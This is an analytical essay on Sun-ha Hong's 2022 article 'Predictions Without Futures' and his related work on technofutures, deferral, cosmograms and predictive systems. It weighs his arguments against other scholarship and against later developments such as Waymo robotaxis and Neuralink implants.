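# Sun-ha Hong's "Predictions Without Futures" and the politics of technological forecasting

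## The open future and Hong's earlier work, to 2021

*Predictions Without Futures* (2022), an article by the media scholar Sun-ha Hong in *History and Theory*, is about technofutures, widely shared pictures of the future organised around a coming technology. Hong argues that today's technofutures promise radical change but in practice enforce "closure and sameness". His main example is the belief that AI prediction can solve every kind of social problem. He treats that belief as a cosmogram, a picture of the whole world that gives people a common reference for how facts and values relate. In his view, repeated public demonstrations of prediction do much more to sustain such a future than accurate forecasts do. This account is based on the journal's abstract, passages that commentators have quoted and Hong's other writings.

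Hong has worked at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill since July 2025, after posts at Simon Fraser University and MIT, and is writing a book also titled *Predictions Without Futures*, according to *Sun-ha Hong*, a profile from CITAP, one of the university's research centres. He draws on science and technology studies, the study of how scientific knowledge, technical systems and society affect one another. *What is STS?*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, traces the field back to the period between the world wars.

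### The open future

The open future is the modern idea that the future is undetermined and that human decisions can shape it. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck traced the idea through changes in political vocabulary in *The Temporalisation of Concepts*, a paper he first presented in Paris in 1975. In the Aristotelian tradition, democracy was one of a small set of constitutions, each with its own form of decline, and history could only move from one to another. Someone who knew the past therefore knew the range of possible futures. By the end of the eighteenth century, German admirers of the French Revolution were calling themselves democrats. For them, democracy meant an identity of rulers and ruled that people had a duty to approach but would never fully reach, an idea they could not have learned from any past state. Experience of the past and expectations about the future had begun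 to "drift apart".

Koselleck found the same shift in the word "progress", which came to stand for a future that was open and also increasingly controllable. Hong starts from this link between openness and control, describing the open future as both a promise that human beings will determine what comes and an "injunction to control". Koselleck also noted that once a political idea no longer rests on past experience, nobody can use experience to confirm or refute it, and a particular social group can then occupy the future with its own projections. Hong makes much the same complaint about the technology industry.

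In *Can a Predicted Future Still Be an Open Future?*, Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni (2024) explain how the sociologist Niklas Luhmann defined the open future more exactly. For Luhmann, the future is a horizon that moves with the observer, so each present has its own future and nobody ever reaches it. He distinguished the "present future", the future as people picture it today, from the "future present", what turns out to be the case when the later date comes. A forecast that gives an event a 37 percent chance belongs to the present future because it measures what the forecasters know now. Whether the event then happens belongs to the future present. Esposito and colleagues illustrate the change to the modern view by replacing Aristotle's question of whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow with the question of whether to risk causing one.

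People base decisions partly on forecasts, and those decisions shape the future, so a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Performativity is the capacity of a statement about the future to change what people do now, whether or not the statement is accurate. In *Open Future*, Esposito gives the example of a commodity whose price everyone expects to rise. Buyers may switch to other goods, which makes the price fall, or speculators may push it higher than it would otherwise have gone. The forecast affects the price in both cases, but in the first it also turns out to be wrong. Whether a prediction failed is therefore a poor guide to how much influence it had, and most of Hong's argument depends on this.

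### The Historical Futures series

Hong's article formed part of "Historical Futures", a series that History and Theory ran with the theorists of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon and Marek Tamm. In the opening essay, *Historical Futures* (2021), Simon and Tamm asked contributors to study the many ways in which people connect their understanding of the past with their expectations of the future. They suggested examining the kind of transition people imagine, such as steady progress, exponential growth or a sudden break, and the practices through which people anticipate it, from science fiction to financial trading. They also proposed scales for classifying imagined futures, such as short-term to long-term or utopian to catastrophic. On the scale from uncertain to determined outcomes, they put algorithmic prediction among the practices that reduce the openness of the future. Contributors were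 otherwise free to choose their topic and format, according to the newsletter of ICHTH, an international commission on the history and theory of historiography.

The editors, Simon and Tamm, thought that Koselleck's categories no longer fitted the newest futures, which the modern mind could not have imagined. In their view, a machine superintelligence or an Earth that can no longer support human life would break the connection with the past, so that experience offers no guide at all. Hong's article is in tension with this thesis because Hong saw old futures recurring.

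When the series ended after four years, its editors, Simon and Tamm (2024), returned to the question in *The Opening of Historical Futures* and called the closure of the future a "persisting myth". They argued that the future cannot be closed while people still contest it and many rival versions circulate. This is a serious objection to any general claim of closure, but it has less force against the narrower claim that many futures may circulate while only a few attract money and institutional support. Hong had already made that narrower case in a study of one technofuture and its afterlife.

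### Ubiquitous computing and the date that moved

Hong (2021), in *Technofutures in Stasis*, revisited ubiquitous computing, or "ubicomp", a 1990s vision in which small, wirelessly connected computers would fill people's surroundings and go unnoticed. The idea came from PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and its champion was Mark Weiser, a PARC technologist who died in 1999. *The origins of ubiquitous computing research at PARC in the late 1980s*, by Weiser, Gold and Brown, traced it to a late-1987 proposal for wall-sized flat displays. Hong compared Weiser's papers at Stanford, which include grant proposals, drafts, notes for talks, press clippings and material from television programmes, with the later promotion of "smart" devices.

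PARC sold only one explicitly ubicomp device in Weiser's lifetime, an electronic whiteboard named the Liveboard. Its planned successors, a tablet and a smaller handheld, remained prototypes. Weiser left in 1996 to found a company for such devices, but it failed to find a market and he returned about a year later. After a 1993 workshop, one PARC researcher admitted to still not knowing what the project was, while another thought the vagueness was an advantage and wanted ubicomp to "be all things to all people".

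Weiser's article spread through its story. In 1991 the editor of Scientific American asked him for an agenda-setting article rather than a "catalogue of widgets". Weiser's early drafts covered data rates and network cells in detail. Over several months he and his colleagues cut most of that, and readers remembered the remaining sketch of Sal, an office worker surrounded by smart pens and talking alarm clocks. Bill Gates recommended the article to Microsoft's executives within days of its release, and by 2021 it had more than 17,000 citations. People in several companies and laboratories began to plan around a description of machines that mostly did not exist, which is a very ordinary form of performativity.

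The best evidence in the study is a pair of sentences from two of Weiser's funding proposals. In 1990 he applied to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, for money to do the basic research behind ubicomp, and he won the grant. The proposal described the outcome this way: "December, 1993. This work ends, the future begins." In 1994, after that contract had ended, he submitted a new proposal for the further work that the "future world" of ubicomp required. Its last line repeated the promise with a later date: "December 31, 1997. This work ends, the future begins."

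Hong reads this as deferral, the repeated moving of a promised technology's arrival to a later date. The two proposals could illustrate Luhmann's 1976 essay "The Future Cannot Begin", but they are thin evidence by themselves. Both dates mark the end of a contract, and an applicant may end a proposal with a grand claim without intending it as a forecast. Hong's case is stronger when he adds the record of smart devices in the following decades. Commentators dismissed them as a flop in 2007, then listed them among the trends that would define 2013 and 2014. In 2017 reporters found that buyers of Juicero, a 400-dollar connected juicer, could squeeze its juice packs just as well by hand. The company folded that year, but the overall market for smart devices kept growing.

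### The waiting room

Hong compares this situation to a waiting room, with the promised future behind a door. People in the room arrange their plans and beliefs around that future and neglect the problems around them, partly because they treat those problems as already solved on the other side. Everyone crowds around the keyhole, which shows only a small part of what might be there. Unlike the word "delay", the image conveys that waiting itself does harm. Hong takes this point from Genevieve Bell and Paul Dourish, who earlier described ubiquitous computing as a future always just around the corner and wrote about the losses that accumulate in the meantime. He calls the result foreclosure, a narrowing of the futures people can seriously consider or choose.

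Hong uses the anthropology of ritual to explain why people keep taking part in technological forecasting after so many disappointments. Victor Turner had described how rituals such as initiations take people partly outside the ordinary rules so that the community can change their position within it. Hong thinks that constant talk about coming technology similarly loosens standards of proof, letting companies make claims that would need better support elsewhere. From Roy Rappaport he takes the point that a ritual needs only a minimum of participation. A church can continue without every member believing fully and literally in God, as long as they keep coming on Sundays for whatever mixture of reasons. In the same way, people may resent how much data their devices collect, feel resigned to it and keep using them. Since 2016 Google has held its annual developer conference in an outdoor amphitheatre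 usually booked for music festivals, where crowds of thousands cheer the announcements and can enjoy the show without being sure that the product will work.

This explains fairly well how people can mock smart gadgets while the market for them grows. It also makes the theory hard to test, because enthusiasm and grudging use both count as taking part. Hong acknowledges outright failures such as Google Glass, but replies that rejecting a product gives nobody the power to choose a different future. That seems right for prisoners under surveillance, travellers facing biometric border checks and workers whose employers track their productivity, all of whom he mentions. It is much less obviously right for someone who just doesn't want a connected fridge.

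### The same office and the same kitchen

The study's title refers to a stasis in social relations, which Hong considers more important than the recycling of gadgets. His main example is a 1992 Palo Alto Weekly piece about a day in "The Office of the 21st Century". An elevator greets Kris, a white-collar worker, by name, takes her to the right floor and displays a message from a colleague who wants a project analysis. She presses a button to add the message to her to-do list. Everything around the work has become faster, but the work still consists of meetings, e-mail and reports. Nobody in the story asks who else might use the building's record of where Kris is.

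PARC's way of working partly explains the narrowness. Its researchers looked for frustrations in their own daily routine, built things to remove them and tested these on themselves. One result was a coffee pot that announced when the coffee was ready. The user they imagined therefore resembled a PARC researcher. Privacy also received little attention. One colleague wrote on a draft of the Scientific American article that Weiser needed "at least" to acknowledge it as a major concern, and Hong judges that Weiser barely did so in the published version.

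Hong's examples of household technology go back further, to a French postcard of about 1899 that shows an electric floor scrubber of the year 2000 with a maid supervising it. Another example is a 1960s advertisement for the Honeywell Kitchen Computer, which expressed the hope that a housewife could cook as well as the machine could compute. Hong discusses these alongside the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's finding that new electric appliances did not necessarily reduce the hours women spent on housework, because expectations of a good housewife also rose. In *Same Old*, an essay for the magazine Real Life, he made the point for a wider public using The Jetsons, a 1962 cartoon in which a family has a robot maid but the wife still serves the drinks when her husband comes home from the office.

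Hong acknowledges that Weiser does not fit the pattern neatly. In a 1993 talk, Weiser drew on phenomenology and feminist thought and rejected the idea of "computers magically meeting our desires". These concerns were lost as his vision spread. In 1991, a newspaper had already interpreted it as sodas arriving by pneumatic tube for a man on a couch.

The 2021 study doesn't settle how much depictions of the future themselves help to foreclose alternatives. Hong picked his examples to show a pattern and did not set out to count how many forecasts of the period imagined work or family life differently. A magazine scenario also can't show that offices stayed as they were because of such scenarios. He seems aware of the problem, since he attributes the foreclosure to the institutions that fund, legitimate and repeat certain futures, and says that many others are possible on paper. But if those institutions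 are the main cause, the technofuture may be more a symptom of foreclosure than a source of it.

Hong also concedes that ubicomp and the related research on miniature computers, wireless networks and sensors eventually "delivered many concrete inventions". He gives this concession only one sentence, but it is more important than that suggests. In Connector Supplier's *Mark Weiser and the Origins of the Internet of Things*, Weiser's biographer John Tinnell says that the PARC tab or pad "would become what we have today", though Weiser's group had wanted devices that connected people with their surroundings, not just screens to stare at. The vision therefore anticipated an important class of machines. Hong's statement that technofutures do not "predict" anything is too strong, and his study could not have established it, because he expressly left the comparison of actual inventions aside. The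 arrival of the tablet does not, however, refute his claim about social relations.

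## What the 2022 article argues

In the 2022 article, Hong moved from ubiquitous computing to technofutures in general and tried to explain why broken promises do them so little harm. Bill Benzon quoted several of the article's central passages in *Prediction as a way of foreclosing the future* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna.

### The breakthrough

Hong argues that technology has inherited the promise of the open future. People see technology as impersonal and neutral, so their belief in it has survived their disappointment with ideologies. A company that promises a new machine can usually put off questions about who will pay for it and who will lose by it, which a political party has to answer when it promises a new society. Many people distrust technology firms and still assume that new technology will determine what the next decades look like.

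In AI, the promise takes the form of an expected "breakthrough", after which society changes irreversibly. The best-known version is the singularity, the idea that machines will improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer what follows. Hong notes that its proponents present it as the only possible future, although they have promised and postponed it since the 1960s. He compares the legitimacy they gain from this sense of inevitability to the legitimacy that early liberals sought in laws of nature and that the French monarchy before 1789 sought in the divine.

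Expecting a breakthrough also changes how people see the present. Hong writes that AI promises "a disconnection" from past and present. Simon and Tamm saw such a break as a real feature of the newest futures. Hong treats it as part of the sales pitch, because if nothing before the breakthrough counts, nobody has to work through the history of a political problem to solve it. In his satirical examples, virtual reality solves the problems of reality by being virtual, and cryptocurrency solves those of currency by not being currency. Transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology, solves the problem of people by transcending humanity. Existing inequality also seems less worth addressing if technology will supposedly soon make it irrelevant.

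Hong supports this step more with satire than with evidence. Only surveys could show whether people who expect a breakthrough care less about inequality today, and someone could just as well want a stronger welfare state because they expect powerful AI. Hong's claim is easier to defend if he is describing a kind of excuse. For example, an official who expects software to clear a backlog next year has a reason not to hire staff this year.

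### Borrowing from the future

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, announced that truly intelligent machines would arrive by the 1970s. About half a century later, Elon Musk claimed that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, could make speech unnecessary within five to ten years. In the passages that Benzon quotes, Hong pairs these claims and says that nobody should take Musk's as a meaningful statement about a concrete outcome. He calls it a "dutifully traditional performance", another of the rituals of half-belief he described in earlier work. He argues that such predictions serve to "borrow legitimacy and plausibility from the future" so that people can act on them now.

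Hong claims that technofutures become more entrenched the longer they go unfulfilled. Performativity, the way a prediction changes what people do, makes sense of this claim. An investor who believes that a machine is five years away might fund a laboratory today. A ministry that shares the belief might change its training plans, and a rival company might start its own project to avoid falling behind. Five years later, the laboratory, the new plans and the rival project would all exist regardless of what the machine could do, and the people involved would have good reasons to announce a new date.

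Hong describes the future in this role as an "epistemic black market". "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, and people in this market trade claims that would not be accepted under the usual rules. A company that says its car drives itself today can expect regulators and customers to check, but if it says the car will drive itself soon, people accept simulations and talk of innovation where they would otherwise want proof. The promise is valuable because it attracts optimism and investment, and when one promise wears out, another replaces it. The phrase seems to be older than the article, since Hong quotes it from a sentence where it is already in quotation marks. Benzon's excerpt does not name its author.

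Hong's product examples are cars that can really drive themselves "without alarming swerves" and facial recognition that can really determine a person's sexuality. Their final justification, he says, always lies in the near future, which partly shields them from tests of viability "or even morality". The examples differ more than this suggests. Engineers may be able to fix a car that swerves, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. Faces may not reliably indicate sexuality, and software that could infer it from them would be more dangerous, since governments that punish homosexuality could use it. Waiting for a better car can therefore be reasonable, but greater accuracy would not answer the moral objection to this use of facial recognition.

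The history of AI also counts against the idea that failed predictions have no consequences. The British and US governments cut funding for AI research in the 1970s after its early promises went unmet, and money became scarce again at the end of the 1980s, in periods researchers call AI winters. Minsky's forecast was one of a series of claims that hurt his field for years. The broader expectation of intelligent machines survived, and a later generation took it up with new methods and new predicted dates. Hong's claim fits that expectation much better than it fits what happened to particular researchers and laboratories.

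### A picture with room for many definitions

Hong explains this durability with the cosmogram, an idea he takes from the historian of science John Tresch. Tresch used the word in *Technological World-Pictures* (2007) for concrete, public objects in which people depict the whole universe and the connections within it. His examples include Tibetan mandalas, cathedrals, Newton's *Principia* and search engines.

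Tresch describes one cosmogram at length, the Temple of Humanity in Rio de Janeiro. Followers of the French philosopher Auguste Comte built it in the 1890s for a religion based on science. Its front steps represent the sciences in the order Comte thought they had matured, from mathematics up to sociology and morality. Inside, the first bust on the left is of Gutenberg, under the title "Modern Industry". A visitor could learn in one building what exists, how people come to know it and what they should value. Reformers who helped build the modern Brazilian state met at the temple, and Tresch saw a hand-painted first sketch of the national flag there, with its motto, "Order and Progress".

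Hong thinks a technofuture gives people a common reference point, which they can share without fully believing in it or agreeing on a particular technology. Someone who predicts intelligent robots by a certain year renews familiar beliefs, such as that technology can solve social problems and that humans will transcend their limits. Listeners can supply their own definitions of intelligence, robots and progress. An investor, a general and a hospital manager can all support "AI" while wanting different things from it. One PARC researcher valued ubiquitous computing for this kind of vagueness. A missed date then refutes only one version of the future, and most of the people who share the broader vision were never committed to that version.

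Tresch, however, meant the concept for almost the opposite purpose. He was writing against the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that modern technology makes people see everything as a stock of resources, and against critics who describe technology as uniform and suffocating. Tresch suggested that the simplest antidote was to write "cosmograms" in the plural. Many of them circulate at any time, people keep contesting and altering them, and they can offer unification "without requiring uniformity". He contrasted the temple with the World Social Forum, which met in Porto Alegre in 2005 under the motto "Another World Is Possible".

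If today's technofutures enforce closure, Hong still needs to explain why one picture of the future crowds out the others, because the concept of the cosmogram doesn't. Money and institutional backing, which he stressed in the ubicomp study, are the obvious possible explanations. The picture is also vague, which may make it harder to attack than a definite plan, because people who believe in technological progress in general can concede almost any particular criticism and keep believing.

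### Demonstrations

People can visit, read or hold a cosmogram in Tresch's sense. The belief that AI can solve every social problem is more abstract, so it needs objects and events to make it visible. In Hong's account, "ritualized demonstrations of predictive time" do this. The phrase seems to mean occasions when an audience experiences the world as something that machines can anticipate. Examples in the abstract of his lecture for the University of Michigan's Digital Studies Institute, *Predictions Without Futures / Of Cosmograms and Clockwork*, include Amazon's warehouses, the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, and the 10,000 Year Clock, a giant mechanical clock intended to run for ten millennia in a mountain in Texas.

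Hong's oldest example is Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck, which appeared to eat grain, digest it and excrete the remains. The duck drew audiences even though it digested nothing and Vaucanson had loaded the droppings beforehand.

Tresch (2024), in *Big pictures after Dawn*, describes a case from the computer age that closely fits Hong's argument. At the 1964 New York World's Fair, IBM received thousands of visitors a day in a giant egg-shaped pavilion. Hydraulic pistons lifted a steep bank of seats into the egg, where films and slides on many screens showed traffic, a football game and a dinner party, along with the mathematical principles behind them. Visitors learned that computers could make all of this more efficient. In the domestic scenes, men in suits commuted and women planned parties. IBM's audience saw a new way of calculating American society but very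 little change in the society itself. Not everyone accepted this picture, as protesters outside showed when they objected that the fair gave African Americans so few jobs.

Some demonstrations are good evidence. Vaucanson's mechanical duck proved nothing about digestion, but a car that crosses a city with nobody in the driver's seat has driven itself, at least on that route and in that weather. Hong's contrast between demonstrations and accurate predictions is too simple for cases like the car. It would help to ask whether the audience could have seen the machine fail.

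### Forecasts about people

Hong also uses "prediction" for the output of predictive systems, software that scores or classifies people or events to anticipate behaviour. In the Digital Studies Institute abstract, he connects the two senses of the word: the technical claim that models built on data can anticipate such things as criminality or emotion, and the "mythological" habit of treating history as an extrapolation of known technological advances.

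The belief that technology sets the course of history and the belief that software can predict human behavior make each other more believable. If technology sets the course of history, a police department that buys scoring software is only keeping up, and the software's errors look like early faults that will be fixed. Every system that seems to foresee a crime makes it easier to think that society is predictable. Hong concludes that people can then think of social problems only as things to calculate and control. The control is never complete, so complete control remains a goal for the next system.

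Hong had already described the moral pressure behind such systems in *The Moralisation of Predictivity in the Age of Data-Driven Surveillance* (2020), which examined the growth of counter-terrorist surveillance in the United States during the 2010s. Anyone reluctant to adopt a new system appeared to be neglecting a duty, and ordinary people were likewise expected to live in ways that machines could read. Hong compares this with a 1976 argument by Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the early chatbot ELIZA. Weizenbaum argued that people would have to make themselves legible to machines well before anyone built machines in the full image of people.

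*Prediction as Extraction of Discretion*, which Hong presented at a computing conference in 2022 and published in the journal *Big Data and Society* in 2023, is about who gains from prediction. Hong uses "discretion" to mean the everyday ability to define one's own situation. A bus driver exercises it by waiting for a passenger who is running, and a teenager exercises it by standing on a street corner without having to explain why. Hong argues that prediction is primarily a social model for extracting this ability from some people and concentrating it in others, rather than a technical means of knowing what will happen. In his view, new methods of producing knowledge have long redistributed decision-making power in this way.

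Hong uses policing as an example of extraction by design, because existing interests determine what the police measure and what they persistently leave out. Police departments, for instance, have the times and addresses of reported burglaries, but few have comparable records of employers who underpay their staff. A model trained on the burglary reports will send officers to certain streets, and better statistics won't enable it to find those employers.

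His other case is the prediction of productivity at work, which he places in a long tradition of managers taking discretion from workers to get more labour out of them. Behaviour becomes more predictable for the client of the prediction, such as a manager or police officer, which often makes life less predictable for the employee or city resident being predicted. For example, a shop that matches its staffing to a forecast of customer numbers can control its labour costs more closely, but its employees may learn only a few days ahead which hours they will work and what they will earn.

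This part of Hong's argument, which doesn't depend on cosmograms, would be the easiest to test, since researchers can count late shift changes or repeated police stops. The word "often" matters, though, because a published scoring rule can also protect people from the whims of loan officers and supervisors, who never treated everyone equally well.

### Precision medicine

Esposito and colleagues ask whether a predicted future can still be open, and they cite Hong as another contributor to the series who also starts from the open future. They agree with him that algorithmic prediction is valuable less for forecasting correctly than for handling uncertainty. In a footnote, they disagree with Hong's view that this role comes from a cosmogram that accustoms people to believing in prediction even though events keep refuting the belief. They think that predictions support decisions in the present.

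The argument begins with a difference between two kinds of forecast. A traditional statistical forecast describes a population, and its possible effect on the outcome is a nuisance to the forecaster. An algorithmic forecast typically concerns one case, and its users often want it to change the outcome. When an online shop recommends a product and the customer buys it, the recommendation has helped cause the purchase it predicted. If the customer ignores the recommendation, the system learns from the mistake.

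Precision medicine goes further by fitting treatment to detailed biological and other data about a particular patient. Sequencing a full human genome cost more than ten million dollars in 2006 and less than a thousand in 2021, so oncologists can now look for mutations in individual cancer patients. They call a finding "actionable" if the mutation probably causes disease and can be treated.

A prognostic biomarker, or measurable biological sign, indicates how a disease will probably develop. A predictive biomarker indicates whether a patient is likely to respond to a particular therapy, so its forecast applies only if the patient receives that therapy. Mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 signal a raised risk of breast cancer in a healthy person, while in a cancer patient they can indicate the likelihood of recurrence or identify someone suited to a class of drugs called PARP inhibitors.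 Doctors rank mutations by what they can do about them, starting with those that have an approved drug, then those with an experimental drug, then those for which a drug acts elsewhere in the same biological pathway, and finally those of unknown significance.

A forecast of this kind leaves the future open, because the outcome still depends on what the doctor and patient decide. It gives them a choice they would not otherwise have known about. Esposito and colleagues, following Luhmann, hold that forecasts about an open future are always provisional and that their value lies in how quickly people can correct them.

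If that is right, prediction doesn't inherently close off the future. Whether it does depends partly on who receives the forecast and whether the person it concerns can refuse what follows. A cancer patient can normally decline a drug, but a resident can't decline a patrol sent to their street because of a police model's forecast. Some forecasts are also easier to correct than others. An oncologist can see from later scans whether a tumour is shrinking, but an employer who rejects an applicant because of a low score never learns how that applicant would have done. These differences weaken Hong's broad claim that prediction closes off the future, but they support his narrower claim about discretion.

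Esposito and colleagues make a conceptual argument about medicine and don't report whether patients treated in this way live longer. They also accept that oncologists must rely on algorithms whose steps nobody fully understands, which makes it harder for a patient to question a recommendation. A finding is actionable only if a suitable drug exists or is in development, so earlier decisions about which drugs to develop partly determine which futures a patient can choose.

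Advocates of precision medicine also make large promises, such as the right treatment for the right person at the right time. Esposito and colleagues also quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expected a "Master Algorithm" that could derive all knowledge, past, present and future, from data. They remark that such claims seem completely implausible in a society oriented to an open future. Still, a test that works for one mutation can make such large claims sound more reasonable, which is close to the borrowing of plausibility that Hong describes.

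## AI hype and AI progress, 2023 to 2026

Hong's article came out about three months before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. He summarised it in a thread on 29 August, which the New Savanna post *prediction mania as magical attempt to* (2022) reproduces. In the thread, he described technological futures as fantasies wrapped around a "perpetually broken product" and wrote that the real test of viability "is always deferred to tomorrow". But people could try ChatGPT for themselves, and millions soon did, so Hong had to explain how his argument applied to a technology that had partly arrived.

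### The realness question

In *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI*, Hong (2024) focuses on the questions people ask about generative AI (software that produces text, images or video) rather than on the software itself. Public debate keeps returning to what he calls the "realness question" of whether the software is really intelligent, creative or even sentient. People asked it when an image made with the generator Midjourney won an art prize at a local fair, and again when OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had passed a bar exam. Hong thinks the answer matters less than the effects of asking. In his view, a public that keeps judging how close a machine is to having a mind learns to treat that as the measure of progress, and pays less attention to who owns the machine and what they use it for.

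Hong borrows his explanation from the anthropologist Alfred Gell, who studied how people attribute agency to objects such as portraits, good-luck charms and carved canoes. Viewers see an effect and infer a power behind it, which Gell called abduction. Even sensible people do this with objects that have no mind. Similarly, someone who reads a competent poem from a chatbot may infer a poet's understanding. Hong calls this misrecognition, because the reader takes the output as proof of a process. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine made this kind of inference in 2022, when he announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA must be sentient. Weizenbaum had seen his own secretary respond to ELIZA in a similar way, although he had built it partly to show how little a program needed to seem conversational.

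The misrecognition is "strategic" because some people profit from it. Venture capitalists look for a few enormous successes, so a start-up can use a staged imminent breakthrough as something like collateral for its next round of funding. OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT to shape public expectations before its competitors could. Its leaders then spent months travelling the world to meet heads of state and government, and a share sale in early 2024 valued the company at $80 billion.

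Hong traces the public testing of machines back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought the question whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and offered the game in its place. His rules suited a public performance. The interrogator was to be an average person with five minutes to ask questions, and Turing suggested that the computer wait about thirty seconds before answering a sum. The Loebner Prize staged such tests from 1990 to 2020, and Minsky denounced it as a publicity stunt. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 before a huge audience. Contests like these produce a winner without settling what intelligence is, so someone can always propose another one.

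Hong prefers the Weizenbaum test, suggested by Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy. The test is to ask, of a technology people can build, whether they should build it, who will benefit and who will be worse off. People can ask this without first settling whether a machine thinks.

Hong doesn't quite keep to this position. He also writes that researchers have shown that generative AI does not meaningfully understand language and has no direct path to general intelligence. He thinks fake automation, which only looks as if it works, is the most likely endpoint for products that companies optimise to be minimally convincing. His main argument needs neither claim, because if the question of whether AI is real distracts people from power and ownership, it does so whatever the answer is. By adding a forecast about what the technology will become, he takes the same risk of being wrong as the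 forecasters he criticises.

### Hype and its critics

Meanwhile, other scholars were studying AI hype, the inflated claims that attract money, attention or political support, as a topic in its own right. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) proposed the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, which are hard to check now. The main example is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People disagree about what it is, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money. According to press reports that Belsunces Gonçalves cites, OpenAI and Microsoft used profits of at least 100 billion dollars as the benchmark for achieving it.

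This is close to Hong's account of why vague futures last, but it adds a comparison with technologies that have a single purpose, such as insulin. Their makers find it hard to recover from a failure, whereas promoters of a vague technology can relabel it and carry on.

The dates in Belsunces Gonçalves's paper don't support its description of AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. In 2025 his colleague Demis Hassabis said that it would begin to happen in 2030. The two forecasts were made fourteen years apart, but their dates differ by about two years. The horizon would keep receding only if forecasters kept postponing the date, as AI researchers did after Minsky told Life magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

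In a clip that Hendrix (2026) played to three hype researchers in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Elon Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be no later than 2027. He gave an exact date, but "smarter than any human" is vague, so people will probably still be arguing about the forecast after the deadline.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that much of this dispute is about history. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and contrast them with a looser group of sceptics. The two sides disagree about whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will accelerate. On the last point, Fisher and Severini imagine a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Growth explodes if each innovation makes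 the next easier, but progress eventually stagnates if bottlenecks make it take more and more effort.

In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off in an S-curve, but argues that successive technologies add up to endless exponential growth. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the whole process is itself an S-curve. In 2005 Modis fitted a curve to internet adoption and expected it to stabilise at around 72 percent, but about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet.

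Fisher and Severini say that none of the three questions can be settled by scientific proof. That seems too strong for the third, since economists can measure whether research is speeding up even if they can't say how long it will continue. But their central finding supports Hong, who also thinks that technological forecasts depend on a belief about how history moves. They also conclude that companies and states that believe AGI is coming will do whatever it takes to get there first, so if AGI does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The forecast would then be performative, because it would have helped produce the technology it predicted. This is harder for Hong to account for. He describes very well how predictions attract money while the promised technology fails to arrive, but he says much less about how that money could get the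 technology built.

Blix and Glimmer raise a political objection in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*. They point out that calling something hype is a technical claim that a tool can't do what someone says it can do or soon will. Exposing the exaggeration doesn't change what people are already doing with the tool. Their examples are propaganda, surveillance and wages. The US State Department has used AI to search for foreign students whose speech it dislikes and to cancel their visas. Such a system will flag the wrong people, but if officials want to deport many and frighten the rest, its errors help them. Employers can likewise hold down pay with software that does a job somewhat worse but much more cheaply, an effect like IKEA's on the furniture market.

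Much of this objection doesn't apply to Hong, whose case doesn't require AI to fail. His work on discretion is about the power that predictive systems give to police and managers, and he makes almost the same point about wages in the 2024 article, where he argues that generative AI lowers the value of illustration or journalism by leading customers to believe that whatever passes for the real thing is just as good. The objection does apply where he insists that current systems understand nothing and lead nowhere. Readers who accept that part may conclude that a better model would refute his argument. Blix and Glimmer also make a technical claim when they call AI "inherently unsuited" to telling bullshit from anything else.

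### Cars, implants and faces

Hong's examples of deferral from 2022 have had very different outcomes. Self-driving cars have arrived, at least in some places. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's count from state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By the start of that month, the company was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, it began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

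According to the same regulator's data, Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per hundred rides in the third quarter, and the company kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until the end of July. Despite these limits, the service is working, and anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to hail a ride since 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, so "always deferred" was already doubtful when Hong wrote it.

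Neuralink is a mixed case. According to Vance's *The Merge*, a surgical team gave the company's first implant to Noland Arbaugh, a man paralysed from the neck down, on 28 January 2024, and he then moved a computer cursor by thinking. On 23 July 2026 the company showed a trial participant steering an electric wheelchair in the same way. The device is still in clinical validation, according to *420亿估值背后* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists an active trial in which researchers try to decode words from the thoughts of people with severe speech impairments.

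In 2020, Musk forecast that Neuralink could make speech unnecessary by 2030 at the latest. So far, Neuralink has produced a medical device that may restore some people's ability to communicate. That matters a great deal to them, but it doesn't make speech unnecessary for healthy people. Ubiquitous computing similarly led to useful machines, although the original vision was never realized as described. Hong was right that nobody should have planned around Musk's date, but the idea of a permanently broken product doesn't fit Arbaugh's implant well.

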